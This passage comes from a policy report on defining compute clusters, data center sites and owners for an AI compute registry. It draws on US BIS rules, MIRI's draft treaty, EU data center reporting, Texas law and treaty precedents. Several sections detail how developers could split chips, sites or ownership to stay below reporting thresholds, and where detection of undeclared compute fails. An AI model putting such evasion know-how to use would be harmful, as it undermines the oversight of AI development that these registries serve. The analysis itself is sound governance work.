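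The 2024 proposal removed much of this uncertainty by excluding sparsity and counting the multiplication and addition as two operations, but it didn't name a number format. A company with 60,000 H100s has a capacity of 0.59 × 10^20 at 16 bits and 1.19 × 10^20 at 8 bits, so it must report only if capacity is measured at 8 bits. The wording supports either reading, because "theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format the chip offers, while "for AI training" suggests the format that developers train with. Developers use both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, sometimes in the same training run.

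The gap is wider for newer chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, also works with 4-bit numbers, at roughly 10,000 trillion operations a second without sparsity. At that speed, 10,000 chips reach the threshold, compared with about 40,000 at 16 bits. If "for AI training" excludes formats that developers rarely train with, a cluster of 15,000 Blackwell chips could be exempt one year and covered the next because someone published a better method for 4-bit training.

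The number of chips that triggers reporting can depend even on which data sheet a company uses. Nvidia's earlier sheet rounds the H100's 16-bit speed to 2,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity, which gives a threshold of exactly 100,000 chips. A company with 100,500 H100s would have to report if it used that sheet, but not if it used the later one.

A simple remedy is to multiply a chip's speed without sparsity by the length of the numbers in bits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, uses this method. For the H100, 989.5 times 16 and 1,979 times 8 both equal 15,832, so it no longer matters which of the two formats the filer picks. The treaty rounds the 16-bit speed to 990, for a score of 15,840. The Blackwell figures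 also agree, at about 40,000 for both 4 and 16 bits. The method doesn't give the same score in every format, because the H100 is much slower at the 64-bit arithmetic that some scientists need and scores only about 4,300 there. A registry should therefore specify that a chip's score is the highest it reaches in any format.

### Divided halls, joined campuses and rented chips

The table applies both US definitions to 120,000 H100s belonging to one company. Together the chips have a capacity of 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second, calculated for 16-bit numbers without sparsity. Network speeds are for single links.

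| Arrangement | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One hall, with 400 Gbit/s links throughout | One cluster | One cluster |
| One hall in four blocks of 30,000, joined by 200 Gbit/s links | One cluster | Nothing to report |
| Two campuses of 60,000, joined by an 800 Gbit/s link | Nothing to report | One cluster, if the link is "data center networking" |
| Two campuses of 60,000, joined by a 200 Gbit/s link | Nothing to report | Nothing to report |

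The blocks in the divided hall can still work on one model, though perhaps more slowly. Selling shares to a friend doesn't affect how well the chips work together, but slowing the network does, which should discourage some owners from slowing it just to avoid the rule.

The joined campuses have the opposite problem. An 800 Gbit/s link is well above the cutoff, but divided among the 60,000 chips on one campus it gives each chip about 13 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. The proposal would treat the campuses as one cluster even if the link could carry only a small part of the traffic that ordinary training needs. A better test would compare the speed of the link with the computing capacity on either side of it. The 2023 order avoids this case by requiring a single data center, but it doesn't say whether several buildings on one campus count as one.

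Some networks can also change from week to week. Suppose the owner of the divided hall can use software to join all four blocks at 400 Gbit/s, and does so for one week each quarter. Under the 2024 proposal, the hall contains a reportable cluster only during that week. It isn't clear that changing a setting counts as "developing" a cluster, and the owner hasn't acquired anything. A registry could instead count the largest cluster that the installed equipment can form, much as EU emissions law counts the fuel a boiler could burn.

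Under both definitions, connected chips count even when idle, because capacity is a theoretical maximum, but chips in storage do not count. A company with 90,000 H100s installed and 20,000 in a storeroom is therefore below the threshold until it connects the stored chips. The draft treaty is stricter. It covers chips in the same place even if they are not connected, and it treats broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction.

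If a cloud company owns the undivided hall and rents a quarter of it to each of four customers, the company reports one cluster, and no customer rents enough to report. But renting can also hide a large user. Suppose three cloud companies each own 80,000 H100s and each rent 40,000 to the same developer. The developer can then use 120,000 chips, but neither it nor any of the cloud companies has a cluster above the threshold. In its comments on the proposal, MIRI (2024) asked BIS to collect information about customers who rent less than the reporting threshold, because it feared that some might be trying to avoid it. Whether a customer "possesses" the chips it rents is a separate question about ownership.

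### Training in several places at once

The single data center condition was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. In December 2023, five weeks after the order, Google's technical report on its Gemini models described training the largest one on chips in several data centers. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had also trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers. That November, Microsoft announced that it had connected a new data center in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, more than 600 miles away, so they could share training work.

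The condition also affected the order's rules on foreign customers of US cloud companies. Until the Commerce Department decided otherwise, those rules covered a training run only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster in a single data center. Read literally, they exempted a run of any size split between two data centers.

These companies had fast private networks, but another line of research makes slower networks more useful. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, as the most prominent method for reducing this traffic. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. In the original experiments, eight groups matched the quality of ordinary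 training while communicating 500 times less. If ordinary training needed an average of 300 Gbit/s between two sites, the same reduction would lower the average to 0.6 Gbit/s.

The best-known demonstrations over slow connections are much smaller than the training runs that governments worry about most. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the order's threshold for models. There is good evidence that the largest developers can train across a few sites with fast links, but weaker evidence that anyone could train at that scale over ordinary internet connections.

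Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that policy discussions often confuse distributed training, which runs across several clusters, with decentralised training, which runs on hardware that a community contributes. In their view, both increase the risk of "compute structuring", in which developers divide their computing to stay below a threshold, and make large training runs harder to detect and shut down. The distinction determines who could file with a registry. One company with several sites can report all of them, but a project with a thousand volunteers may have nobody who knows where all the chips are.

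No single network speed can therefore identify all the chips that can train a model together. A speed cutoff is still useful for identifying clusters built for ordinary training, as long as the registry doesn't leave out everything else.

### What commenters told BIS about compute thresholds

Most public comments on thresholds in the 2024 proposal were about AI models, but their arguments also matter for clusters. Omaar (2024) made the most direct objection in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy research group. She called computing power a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less of it can perform better and be more dangerous, and wanted BIS to base thresholds on performance.

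That criticism is fair for model thresholds, because people can test models. It is harder to apply to clusters, since there are no biology or hacking abilities to test until somebody runs a model on the hardware. A government that wants to know where someone could train a powerful model next year has to measure the equipment.

MIRI accepted part of the criticism but told BIS that computing power, though imperfect, seemed to be the best measure available, and that the threshold should be updated often. It estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a cluster of 12,600 H100s could do what had taken 101,000 two years earlier, so a fixed threshold would cover less and less of the activity it was meant to find. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*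 (2024) also supported computing power as "an interim and evolving threshold". But each time BIS lowered the threshold to keep up, the number of entries could rise even if nobody had bought more chips.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that it welcomed the view the rule would give officials of the largest clusters and approved of the limited number of companies affected. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. That range is wide for a rule that measures physical equipment, and the lack of a specified number format could alone explain some of it.

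The industry groups didn't reject compute thresholds. SIIA asked for enough consistency that companies would measure the same thing, and both SIIA and CCIA recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Those principles concern the computing used to train a model. They would help two companies report the same training run in the same way, but they don't specify whether to rate an idle cluster at 16 bits or at 8.

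### Counting chips, owners or power

One alternative is to count chips regardless of how they are networked. Each holder would report how many AI chips it has and where, and the divided hall and the joined campuses would both appear as 120,000 chips. Link speeds could be a separate field instead of a condition for filing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, proposed something similar in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024). Its registry would list individual chips, and chipmakers would separately report large sales so that officials could compare the two sets of figures. But the registry would include only chips in clusters that met the 2023 definition, so it would omit both of the joined campuses.

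A chip registry also has to define a chip. Graphics cards for video games can train small models, and MIRI concedes in the notes to its draft treaty that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips. A Blackwell chip has two pieces of silicon in one package, so a buyer of 40,000 packages could honestly report 40,000 chips or 80,000. EU law has the same difficulty with a kiln and its burners. A simple count would also treat a Blackwell chip and an H100 as equal, although the Blackwell is about two and a half times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic.

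Adding up all the chips one person controls would cover a company that spreads its hardware across many sites. A developer with twelve unconnected sites of 10,000 H100s each has no reportable cluster under either US definition, but it would have to file under this rule because it holds 120,000 chips in total. The rule could, however, miss hardware split among several companies. If four companies each owned one block of the divided hall and agreed to train a model together, each would hold only 30,000 chips. The rule would also need a good test of who controls the chips.

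A threshold could also be set in electricity. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order of July 2025, defines an AI data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. That figure doesn't depend on number format. At their maximum of 700 watts each, 101,000 H100s draw about 71 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers, so the two thresholds are similar in size. But newer chips do more computation per watt, and electricity use doesn't show whether a cluster is training a model or answering users' questions.

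### The 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI published its draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban large training runs and put almost all AI chips under international monitoring, so it sets its cluster threshold far lower than a US agency would. A "covered chip cluster" has more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The chips belong together if they meet any one of three conditions:

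- they are in the same physical place;
- the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s;
- a network lets them perform workloads together.

The US order required a cluster to meet all of its conditions, whereas MIRI joined its conditions with "or", so slowing the network doesn't remove chips in one building from the registry. MIRI's definition also ignores who owns the chips. If three university departments each keep an eight-chip H100 server in the same building, their 24 chips are enough for a covered cluster, though the departments may not know about one another's servers.

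The treaty's figures are consistent. Sixteen H100 chips at 990 trillion operations a second each make 15,840 trillion, and multiplying by 16 bits gives the treaty's other version of the threshold, 253,440. The threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the US one. Two H100 servers with eight chips each are exactly at the threshold and are not covered, but a third server would put them over it. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the treaty requires a developer to report a training run. That is correct at full theoretical speed, but at 40 percent of that speed it would take 18 days.

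As with the three buildings, a low threshold keeps the total complete. If the threshold is 16 H100s, the registry records all 120,000 chips in the divided hall or on the joined campuses, however anyone groups them. The registry can then record network speed as descriptive information, which officials could use to work out which clusters might be used together for training.

The drawback of a low threshold is that many more organizations would have to file. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, by MIRI's estimate, which many universities, hospitals and small companies could afford. BIS expected its own rule to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each, and CCIA and SIIA both thought this much too low. At 333 hours each, 3,000 filers would spend about a million hours a year. The registry would need a much shorter form for its smallest entries, perhaps asking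 only for the model and number of chips, their location and the holder's name.

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a memory test to the definition. Chips now also form a covered cluster if their combined memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. MIRI made the change after simulations suggested that groups of chips too small to register could still train a model together. The new test covers some hardware that the old one left out. For example, seven chips with 192 gigabytes each now exceed the limit, however slow they are.

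A threshold this low would also be well below what governments could check for themselves. *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of a 2026 paper on enforcing AI agreements, estimates that attempts to detect undeclared computing capacity would probably start to fail at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if nobody was concealing it. If people did conceal it, larger amounts might go undetected. For clusters of between 16 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, officials would depend largely on honest filings and on chipmakers' sales records. They could use the registry to add up declared chips, but if it listed no cluster in a town, that would be weak evidence that the town had none.

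## Defining a site: buildings, campuses and power plants

A cluster is defined by how its chips are networked, but an inspector or a grid planner needs an address. Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of computing equipment to send yearly figures to an EU registry. About a third of the EU's data centers appeared in the first round of reporting. Some of the rest may be missing because nobody has settled what counts as one data center.

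### What the EU counts as one data center

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* treats a data center as one structure or a group of structures. An operator with data centers at different locations files separately for each one. If a campus houses more than one data center, each gets its own entry.

These rules don't say when several buildings on a campus form one group of structures and when they are separate data centers. Suppose one operator runs three halls of 400 kW each on the same plot. The operator must file if it treats them as one data center of 1,200 kW, but not if it treats them as three, because each hall is below the 500 kW threshold. The EU's industrial emissions portal would combine equipment that one operator runs on one site, but the data center regulation has no such rule.

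The threshold applies to "installed information technology power demand", the total nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. Cooling doesn't count, so a data center with 450 kW of servers and 150 kW of cooling is below the threshold even though it can draw 600 kW from the grid. An operator that can't determine the installed figure may instead report the rated load, which is the largest equipment load that the building's power and cooling systems can support. A half-empty building might have 450 kW installed and a rated load of 900 kW. The regulation allows this substitution in the reported figure but doesn't make clear whether the rated load also determines who must file.

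An entry gives the data center's name, owner, operator and municipality. It also records whether the data center is a single structure or a group, but not the number of buildings in a group or their addresses. Even an official with full access could struggle to tell whether an entry covers a new hall across the street.

### Tenants, offices and waste heat

Many data centers rent out space. In a colocation data center, the operator sells space, power and cooling, and the customers install their own servers. In a co-hosting data center, the operator provides the servers too. In both cases, only the operator files.

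A colocation operator therefore has to report on machines it doesn't own. It may collect the figures from its customers, if necessary through an anonymous internal system. In the first two reporting rounds, an operator that couldn't get enough data on server and storage capacity could estimate the percentage of computer room floor area its figures covered. These arrangements suit an energy database, but they hide the customers. A company with 2 megawatts (MW) of servers in each of ten colocation data centers has 20 MW in total but no entry of its own in the database.

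The regulation is more precise about shared buildings. If a building has another main purpose, such as offices, the data center's floor area includes only the computer rooms and the equipment that supports them. If a cooling plant serves the whole building, the operator counts a share of the plant's floor area based on the computer rooms' power demand.

Where the boundary is drawn can also change the figures a data center reports, even if it must file either way. Waste heat counts as reused only if it leaves the data center. Suppose a company's data center uses 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of energy a year and sends 2 GWh of heat to the company's office next door. The data center reuses 20 percent of its energy if the boundary excludes the office, but none if the boundary includes it.

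On-site power plants raise the same problem. If a cogeneration unit is inside the boundary, the operator counts the fuel it burns. If it is outside, the operator counts the electricity and heat it delivers. A unit that turns 25 GWh of gas into 10 GWh of electricity and 10 GWh of useful heat therefore adds 25 GWh to the data center's energy use in the first case and 20 GWh in the second.

### Missing filings and mismatched boundaries

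The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, examined the first round of data, which covered 2023. It found reports from 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers (35 percent), and the reporting rate varied greatly between countries.

| | Estimated data centers | Data centers that reported | Share |
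|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |
| **EU** | **2,199** | **770** | **35%** |

The 35 percent isn't a compliance rate. The 770 include 101 data centers of between 100 and 500 kW, which EU law didn't require to report. More than half of these were in Germany, where national law sets the threshold at 300 kW. The estimate of 2,199 relies heavily on a commercial directory in which listing is voluntary, and the consultants found no reliable count of how many data centers exceed 500 kW. One of their tables has 608 filers above that size, while the size classes in another add up to 597. The 608 filers would be 28 percent of those obliged to report if all 2,199 data centers exceeded 500 kW, and 55 percent if only half did.

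The response rate also depends on which directory is used to count data centers. In explaining their method, the consultants used another directory's figure of 529 data centers for Germany. With that figure, Germany's response rate is 63 percent instead of 73 percent for the same filings.

Directories and operators may also group buildings differently. If a directory lists three buildings on a campus and the operator files once for all three, the response rate looks like one in three even though the filing covers all the equipment. The consultants couldn't check for this because the Commission gave them anonymized records that showed only the country.

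Romania and five other countries have no usable data because reports were not filed or not passed on, not because of different boundaries. The consultants blamed late national submissions, trouble with bulk uploads and, in Ireland, the lack of a working collection system. They also found that colocation operators often lacked access to their customers' data or had signed contracts that kept it confidential. That problem comes from the choice of who files, and neither a better boundary nor a fine would fully solve it.

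Some of the filings were plainly wrong. The consultants judged the data from 76.8 percent of the participating data centers reliable. At 183 of them, the implied hours of full-load operation were missing or implausible, and some exceeded the 8,760 hours in a year. The average data center reported 17,075 kW of installed equipment, but the median was 1,287 kW. The average energy use would run that equipment at full load for about 905 hours, or a tenth of the year. A few operators probably entered watts in a field meant for kilowatts.

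For an AI registry, the database's most serious weakness is its measure of server capacity. The consultants warned that this measure may have been too vague to cover servers built around GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use. The EU could therefore know how much electricity an AI data center uses but have a poor idea of how much computing it can do.

These doubts remained after the next round of filings, in 2025. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), from a firm that advises the data center industry, reports that worries about confidentiality compromised those filings. The Netherlands published its data more openly than any other member state, which exposed further quality problems.

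### Public grades for private entries

Outsiders can't easily check where an operator drew its boundary, because the regulation keeps entries for individual data centers confidential and only totals and averages are published. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists requested the full set of indicators in all 27 member states. They met what they call a wall of silence and took the matter to the committee that oversees compliance with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

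On 21 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a new rating scheme that would make some information about data centers public (ManagEnergy, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). The proposal then faced two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). The law firm Linklaters, describing the July draft, expects the first public labels by 15 August 2027 (*Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026). The labels would grade each data center from A to G on energy and on water.

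The energy grade depends on total energy use divided by the energy used by the computing equipment. In the draft, a ratio of 1.15 or less earns an A and a ratio above 1.90 earns a G. Suppose a campus has a new hall that uses 11.5 GWh, of which 10 GWh goes to servers, and an old hall that uses 10 GWh, of which 5 GWh goes to servers. If the halls count as two data centers, their ratios are 1.15 and 2.0 and they get an A and a G, but if they count as one group of structures, the ratio is 1.43 and the grade is in between. Linklaters expects the labels to influence lending and public contracts, so an operator may soon have a financial reason to prefer one boundary to the other.

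The draft would also let smaller data centers and those still under construction take part voluntarily, and would exempt those that support defense and civil protection. Leaving no record of the exempt sites would defeat the purpose of a registry meant to find every large concentration of chips. Such a registry could instead record that a site exists and withhold the details.

### The 75-megawatt rule in Texas

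Texas uses the word "site" to decide which electricity users face extra connection requirements. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires the state's Public Utility Commission to set connection standards for customers whose "total load at a single site" would exceed 75 MW, or a lower threshold if the commission finds one necessary. These customers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the land, and help pay for their connection.

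The statute doesn't define "single site". ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, comes closer in its own rules. They describe a large load as one or more facilities at a single site, with a combined peak demand of at least 75 MW behind one or more common connection points. Combining demand this way makes it harder to split a load by adding a second meter, but the result still depends mostly on what counts as a single site.

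Suppose a developer plans a 120 MW campus. It could create two subsidiaries, put each in charge of a 60 MW building, and request separate connections from different substations. The campus would probably still count as one 120 MW site under a rule based on land, but it might count as two sites, both below the threshold, under a rule based on customers or connection points. Developers have a clear incentive to split projects, but a list of connection requests is poor evidence of how often they do it, since a 60 MW request for half of a larger project looks like any other 60 MW request.

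Senate Bill 6 deals more directly with the opposite problem, counting one data center several times. This happens when planners add up connection requests, because developers sometimes ask several utilities to connect the same project and then build wherever they get power first. The law makes a large customer disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. An AI registry that lists planned sites would need the same disclosure. It could also collect information about related projects nearby, which would help reveal a single project split into several.

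### The gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A data center's power plant may have a different owner on paper and may even be in a different state. The AI company xAI opened its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and brought in gas turbines to help power it. The turbines first ran without an air permit, on the argument that they were temporary and would stay for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, counted as many as 35 turbines and argued that together they were a major source of pollution that needed a permit from the start. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 turbines to CTC Property, an xAI affiliate.

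For its second Memphis data center, xAI put turbines at a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Another affiliate, MZX Tech, applied for the permit there. Mississippi also let turbines start up as temporary equipment, and its permit board approved 41 permanent ones in March 2026. In April, the NAACP sued in federal court, alleging that turbines had run illegally without a permit.

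The dispute has mostly been about whether the turbines were temporary, not where the site ends. US air permitting sets three conditions for treating two operations as one source, covering common control, industrial group and location. Common control looks easy to show here because the affiliates belong to the same company. The other two are harder to meet. Generating electricity and processing data fall into different industrial groups, although regulators sometimes put a supporting plant in the same group as the operation it supports. The Southaven turbines and the Memphis data center also stand on separate land, and each state's regulators issue permits only for equipment in their own state.

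Combining the data center and the power station would add little to the recorded pollution, because a data center's own emissions come largely from backup generators, which the US greenhouse gas program leaves out. Combining them would matter more in a compute registry. An emissions registry could list a power station in Mississippi under MZX Tech while a compute registry listed a data center in Tennessee under another name. The two entries would share no name, address or state, so an official looking for data centers with their own power supply would miss this one unless the registry recorded the link.

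### Two treaty definitions

A national registry may one day have to supply figures for an international declaration. Two arms control agreements offer different models for defining a site. One of them, the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses three levels. A unit is the combination of equipment needed to make, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a relatively self-contained area or building with one or more units. A plant site is a local grouping of one or more plants "under one operational control", including shared offices, laboratories, warehouses and utilities.

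The levels let the convention apply different aggregation rules to different chemicals. Its Schedule 3 lists chemicals that have large commercial uses but could also serve as weapons or their ingredients. A state declares a plant site for these chemicals if at least one plant on it made more than 30 tonnes in the previous year. For most ordinary organic chemicals, the state declares the site if all its plants together made more than 200 tonnes.

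| Three plants on one plant site | Largest plant | Site total | Declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes 12 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical | 12 tonnes | 36 tonnes | No |
| Each makes 80 tonnes of an ordinary organic chemical | 80 tonnes | 240 tonnes | Yes |

Unlike the EU's data center regulation, the convention therefore makes clear which level each threshold applies to. But it leaves open what "operational control" means when several firms work in one place. In a colocation data center, the landlord controls the power and cooling, and each tenant controls its own servers. If states copied the convention's wording for AI, one state might declare a building with four tenants as a single site, while another might declare a similar building as four.

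The Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which gives nuclear inspectors wider access than earlier agreements, defines a site as the area that the state itself marks out in the design information it gives the agency for a nuclear facility. But the state must include installations at the same location that provide or use essential services, such as waste treatment. It must also supply a map and describe every building on the site.

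This settles the boundary of each site, because both sides have the same map and an inspector who asks to enter a building can check whether it is inside the line. But two states with identical facilities may draw different lines. A state also has a reason to draw a tight line, because inspectors can ask to visit any place on a site, normally with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two hours'. In an AI registry, a state could leave a new data hall outside the line by arguing that it provides no essential service to the old one, even if both are used together to train models.

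A registry used for either kind of declaration would need entries smaller than a site, such as one record per building, so that a state could combine them to match whatever definition the treaty adopts.

### A draft definition of an AI site

These precedents suggest separating what operators report from where the registry draws the line. The operator of each building with at least 100 kW of AI chips would file a record of the building's address, power supply and occupants, and the chips in each computer room. The registrar would then group the buildings using a fixed definition:

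1. An AI site is one such building, together with any others within one kilometre that share an operator, an electricity connection, a cooling plant or a private data cable with it. The registrar repeats this test for every building it adds.
2. Roads, railways, rivers, property lines and state borders don't divide a site.
3. A site includes any power or cooling plant that sends it more than half of the plant's yearly output through private lines or pipes, however far away the plant is and whoever owns it.
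4. A data cable to a building more than a kilometre away doesn't join two sites. The registry records the cable, its speed and the site at the other end.

The low threshold for buildings, 100 kW, matters more than the exact distance. About 140 Nvidia H100 chips draw that much power at 700 watts each. If the operator of the three 400 kW halls fills them with AI chips, it files for each hall, and the registrar can add the three together to get 1,200 kW, even if the operator regards them as separate data centers.

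| Test case | Building records | AI sites |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's two 40 MW halls, on opposite sides of a public road | 2 | 1, of 80 MW |
| An office building where two tenants each have 300 kW of AI chips | 1 | 1, of 600 kW |
| One company's two 60 MW halls, 30 kilometres apart and joined by private fiber | 2 | 2, of 60 MW each, with a recorded link |

The campus crossed by a road clearly counts as one site, because its halls are close together and have the same operator. Moving one hall into a subsidiary wouldn't make it a separate site if the two still shared a power connection or a private cable. The owner could separate them only by using different operators and duplicating the connections, which would cost money and make the halls less useful for joint training.

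The shared building is harder, because the tenants may not know about each other. Only the landlord, as the building's operator, can see both, but the EU's experience suggests that the landlord may not know which chips they have installed. It should know how much power each room draws, since it sells the power. The landlord could report that figure and the tenants' names, and each tenant could report its own chips. The registrar could compare the two reports to catch underreporting, since a room that draws 300 kW can't be running only 50 H100s. As in the EU regulation, the figures would exclude the offices upstairs.

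The linked halls stay separate sites, but because the link is recorded, an official can apply a network test and treat them as one 120 MW cluster without changing the definition of a site.

The Southaven turbines would belong to the Memphis site if more than half of their output reached the site through private lines. They would keep their own entry in any emissions registry, and the AI registry would store that entry's identifier. A power plant that also sells to the grid could cross the 50 percent threshold from one year to the next, so the registrar should use the plant's average share over several years.

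The draft's main weakness is in crowded districts. If one cloud company owns a data center every 800 metres along a highway, the test joins each to the next, and ten of them form a single site more than seven kilometres long. A maximum width would prevent this, but the registrar would then have to choose where to divide the chain, and a new hall could change the division. Accepting a few very long sites is probably better, because anyone can still use the building records to divide them differently.

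## Defining an owner: chips, buildings, operators and parents

An official who has found a large AI data center also needs to know who is responsible for it. More than one company may truthfully claim to own it, because one may own the land, another the building and a third the chips. The company that decides what the chips compute may own none of these.

### Seven roles

The word "owner" can refer to at least seven parties, and each has different powers.

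| Role | What this party can usually do |
|---|---|
| Landowner | End or refuse to renew a lease of the land |
| Building owner | Choose the tenant or sell the building |
| Chip owner | Sell the chips or move them elsewhere |
| Lender | Take over property or shares if the borrower defaults |
| Operator | Cut the power, let inspectors in, control who logs on |
| Cloud customer | Decide what the rented chips compute |
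| Ultimate parent | Replace the managers of the companies below it |

A university that builds a computer hall on its own land for its own research fills every role except perhaps the lender's. On a rented campus, each role may belong to a different company. There can even be more than one operator, as in a colocation data center.

The registry's purpose determines which role matters most. An export official tracking chips needs to know who owns them, an official responding to an emergency needs to know the operator, and one watching for large training runs needs to know the customer. If the form has a single box marked "owner", honest filers will name parties in different roles.

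### Meta's 20 percent of Hyperion

Meta runs its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but owns only 20 percent of it. On 21 October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital (Meta, 2025). The funds own the other 80 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The two sides agreed to split about $27 billion in development costs in proportion to their stakes.

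Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, the funds paid in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture, according to Fierce Network's *Investment firm to take 80% stake in Meta's Hyperion data center*. Meta agreed to rent back the whole campus once construction is complete. TelecomTV's *Meta Announces Joint Venture with Funds Managed by Blue Owl Capital* reports that the leases have an initial term of four years, with options to extend. Meta also manages the construction and the property.

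If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it during the first 16 years of operations, it may owe the venture a capped payment based on the campus's value at that time. Meta therefore bears part of the risk that the campus loses value, which usually falls on a building's owner.

The $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure. The announced terms don't mention the chips, which wear out much sooner, so Meta presumably buys and owns them. The table is based on that assumption.

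| Test | Recorded for the land and buildings | Recorded for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| More than 25% of the shares | Blue Owl's funds | Meta |
| At least 50% of the shares | Blue Owl's funds | Meta |
| Operational control | Meta | Meta |
| Use of the compute | Meta | Meta |

Raising the ownership threshold from 25 to 50 percent doesn't change who counts as the owner here, but registering chips instead of buildings changes the owner from an investment firm to an AI developer. A registry of buildings would leave Meta out at either threshold, and an official who then called the funds' managers would probably reach people who don't know what the chips are computing. Adding a test of influence, as UK company law does, might bring Meta in, but being a tenant isn't usually enough to qualify.

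Even the funds' place in the table depends on how they hold their 80 percent. If five funds held 16 percent each, none would exceed 25 percent, and Meta would be the largest shareholder but still too small to register. A registry that used only each shareholder's percentage would therefore record nobody, though the UK's rules would probably still attribute the funds' votes to whoever decides how to cast them.

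The lenders' position is less clear. *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025), by the funds' lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, describes the debt as a source of the money that Blue Owl's funds raised, with the investment firm PIMCO among the buyers. Fortune (2025) reports that the venture itself issued the bonds and that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them. After a default, lenders to the venture would normally have a claim on the campus, while lenders to the funds' side would have a claim on its 80 percent stake. Either way, the registered owner could change while Meta went on running the same chips.

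The reverse could happen when a lease ends. If Meta left after four years and another AI company moved in, the operator and the user would both change but the shareholders would stay the same, so a share register would not show the change.

### Companies half-owned by listed companies

US export controls already classify some buyers by who owns them. The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that need a license to receive many US goods. According to DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025), BIS used to extend a listed company's restrictions only to parts of it that weren't separate legal entities, such as branch offices, so a separately incorporated subsidiary wasn't automatically covered.

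The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, published as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. Under the rule, a company faces the same restrictions as listed entities if one or more of them own at least 50 percent of it. The rule is not currently in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The notice uses both "through" and "until" for that date, so it is unclear whether the suspension covers 10 January itself.

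The BIS rule counts both direct and indirect holdings, and it combines the holdings of several listed companies, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* explains. BIS modeled the rule on the Treasury's 50 percent rule for sanctions, according to Kelley Drye's *Decoding BIS’s New 50 Percent Rule*. The Treasury tests each link in a chain of ownership separately instead of multiplying the percentages. If a sanctioned company owns half of a second company, the Treasury treats the second company as sanctioned too, and then applies the same test to whatever that company owns.

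The table compares this method with a share register that applies the UK's 25 percent test and look-through rule to companies as well as people. In each case, nobody else on the Entity List has a stake in the data center company, and the listed companies have no agreement to act together.

| Who owns the data center company | Does the register name a listed company? | Does the Affiliates Rule restrict the data center company? |
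|---|---|---|
| Three listed companies with 20% each | No | Yes, they own 60% between them |
| One listed company with 45% | Yes | No |
| A holding company with 50%, half-owned by a listed company | No | Yes |
| A holding company with 30%, of which a listed company owns 60% | Yes | No |

The two tests disagree in all four cases. The register is meant to identify individual holders who have a lot of influence, so it leaves out three unrelated stakes of 20 percent. The Affiliates Rule is meant to identify companies that mostly belong to restricted parties, even if none of those parties could win a vote alone. In the third case, the listed company's economic interest is only 25 percent. With four levels of half-ownership, it would be about 6 percent, and the company at the bottom would still face the restrictions.

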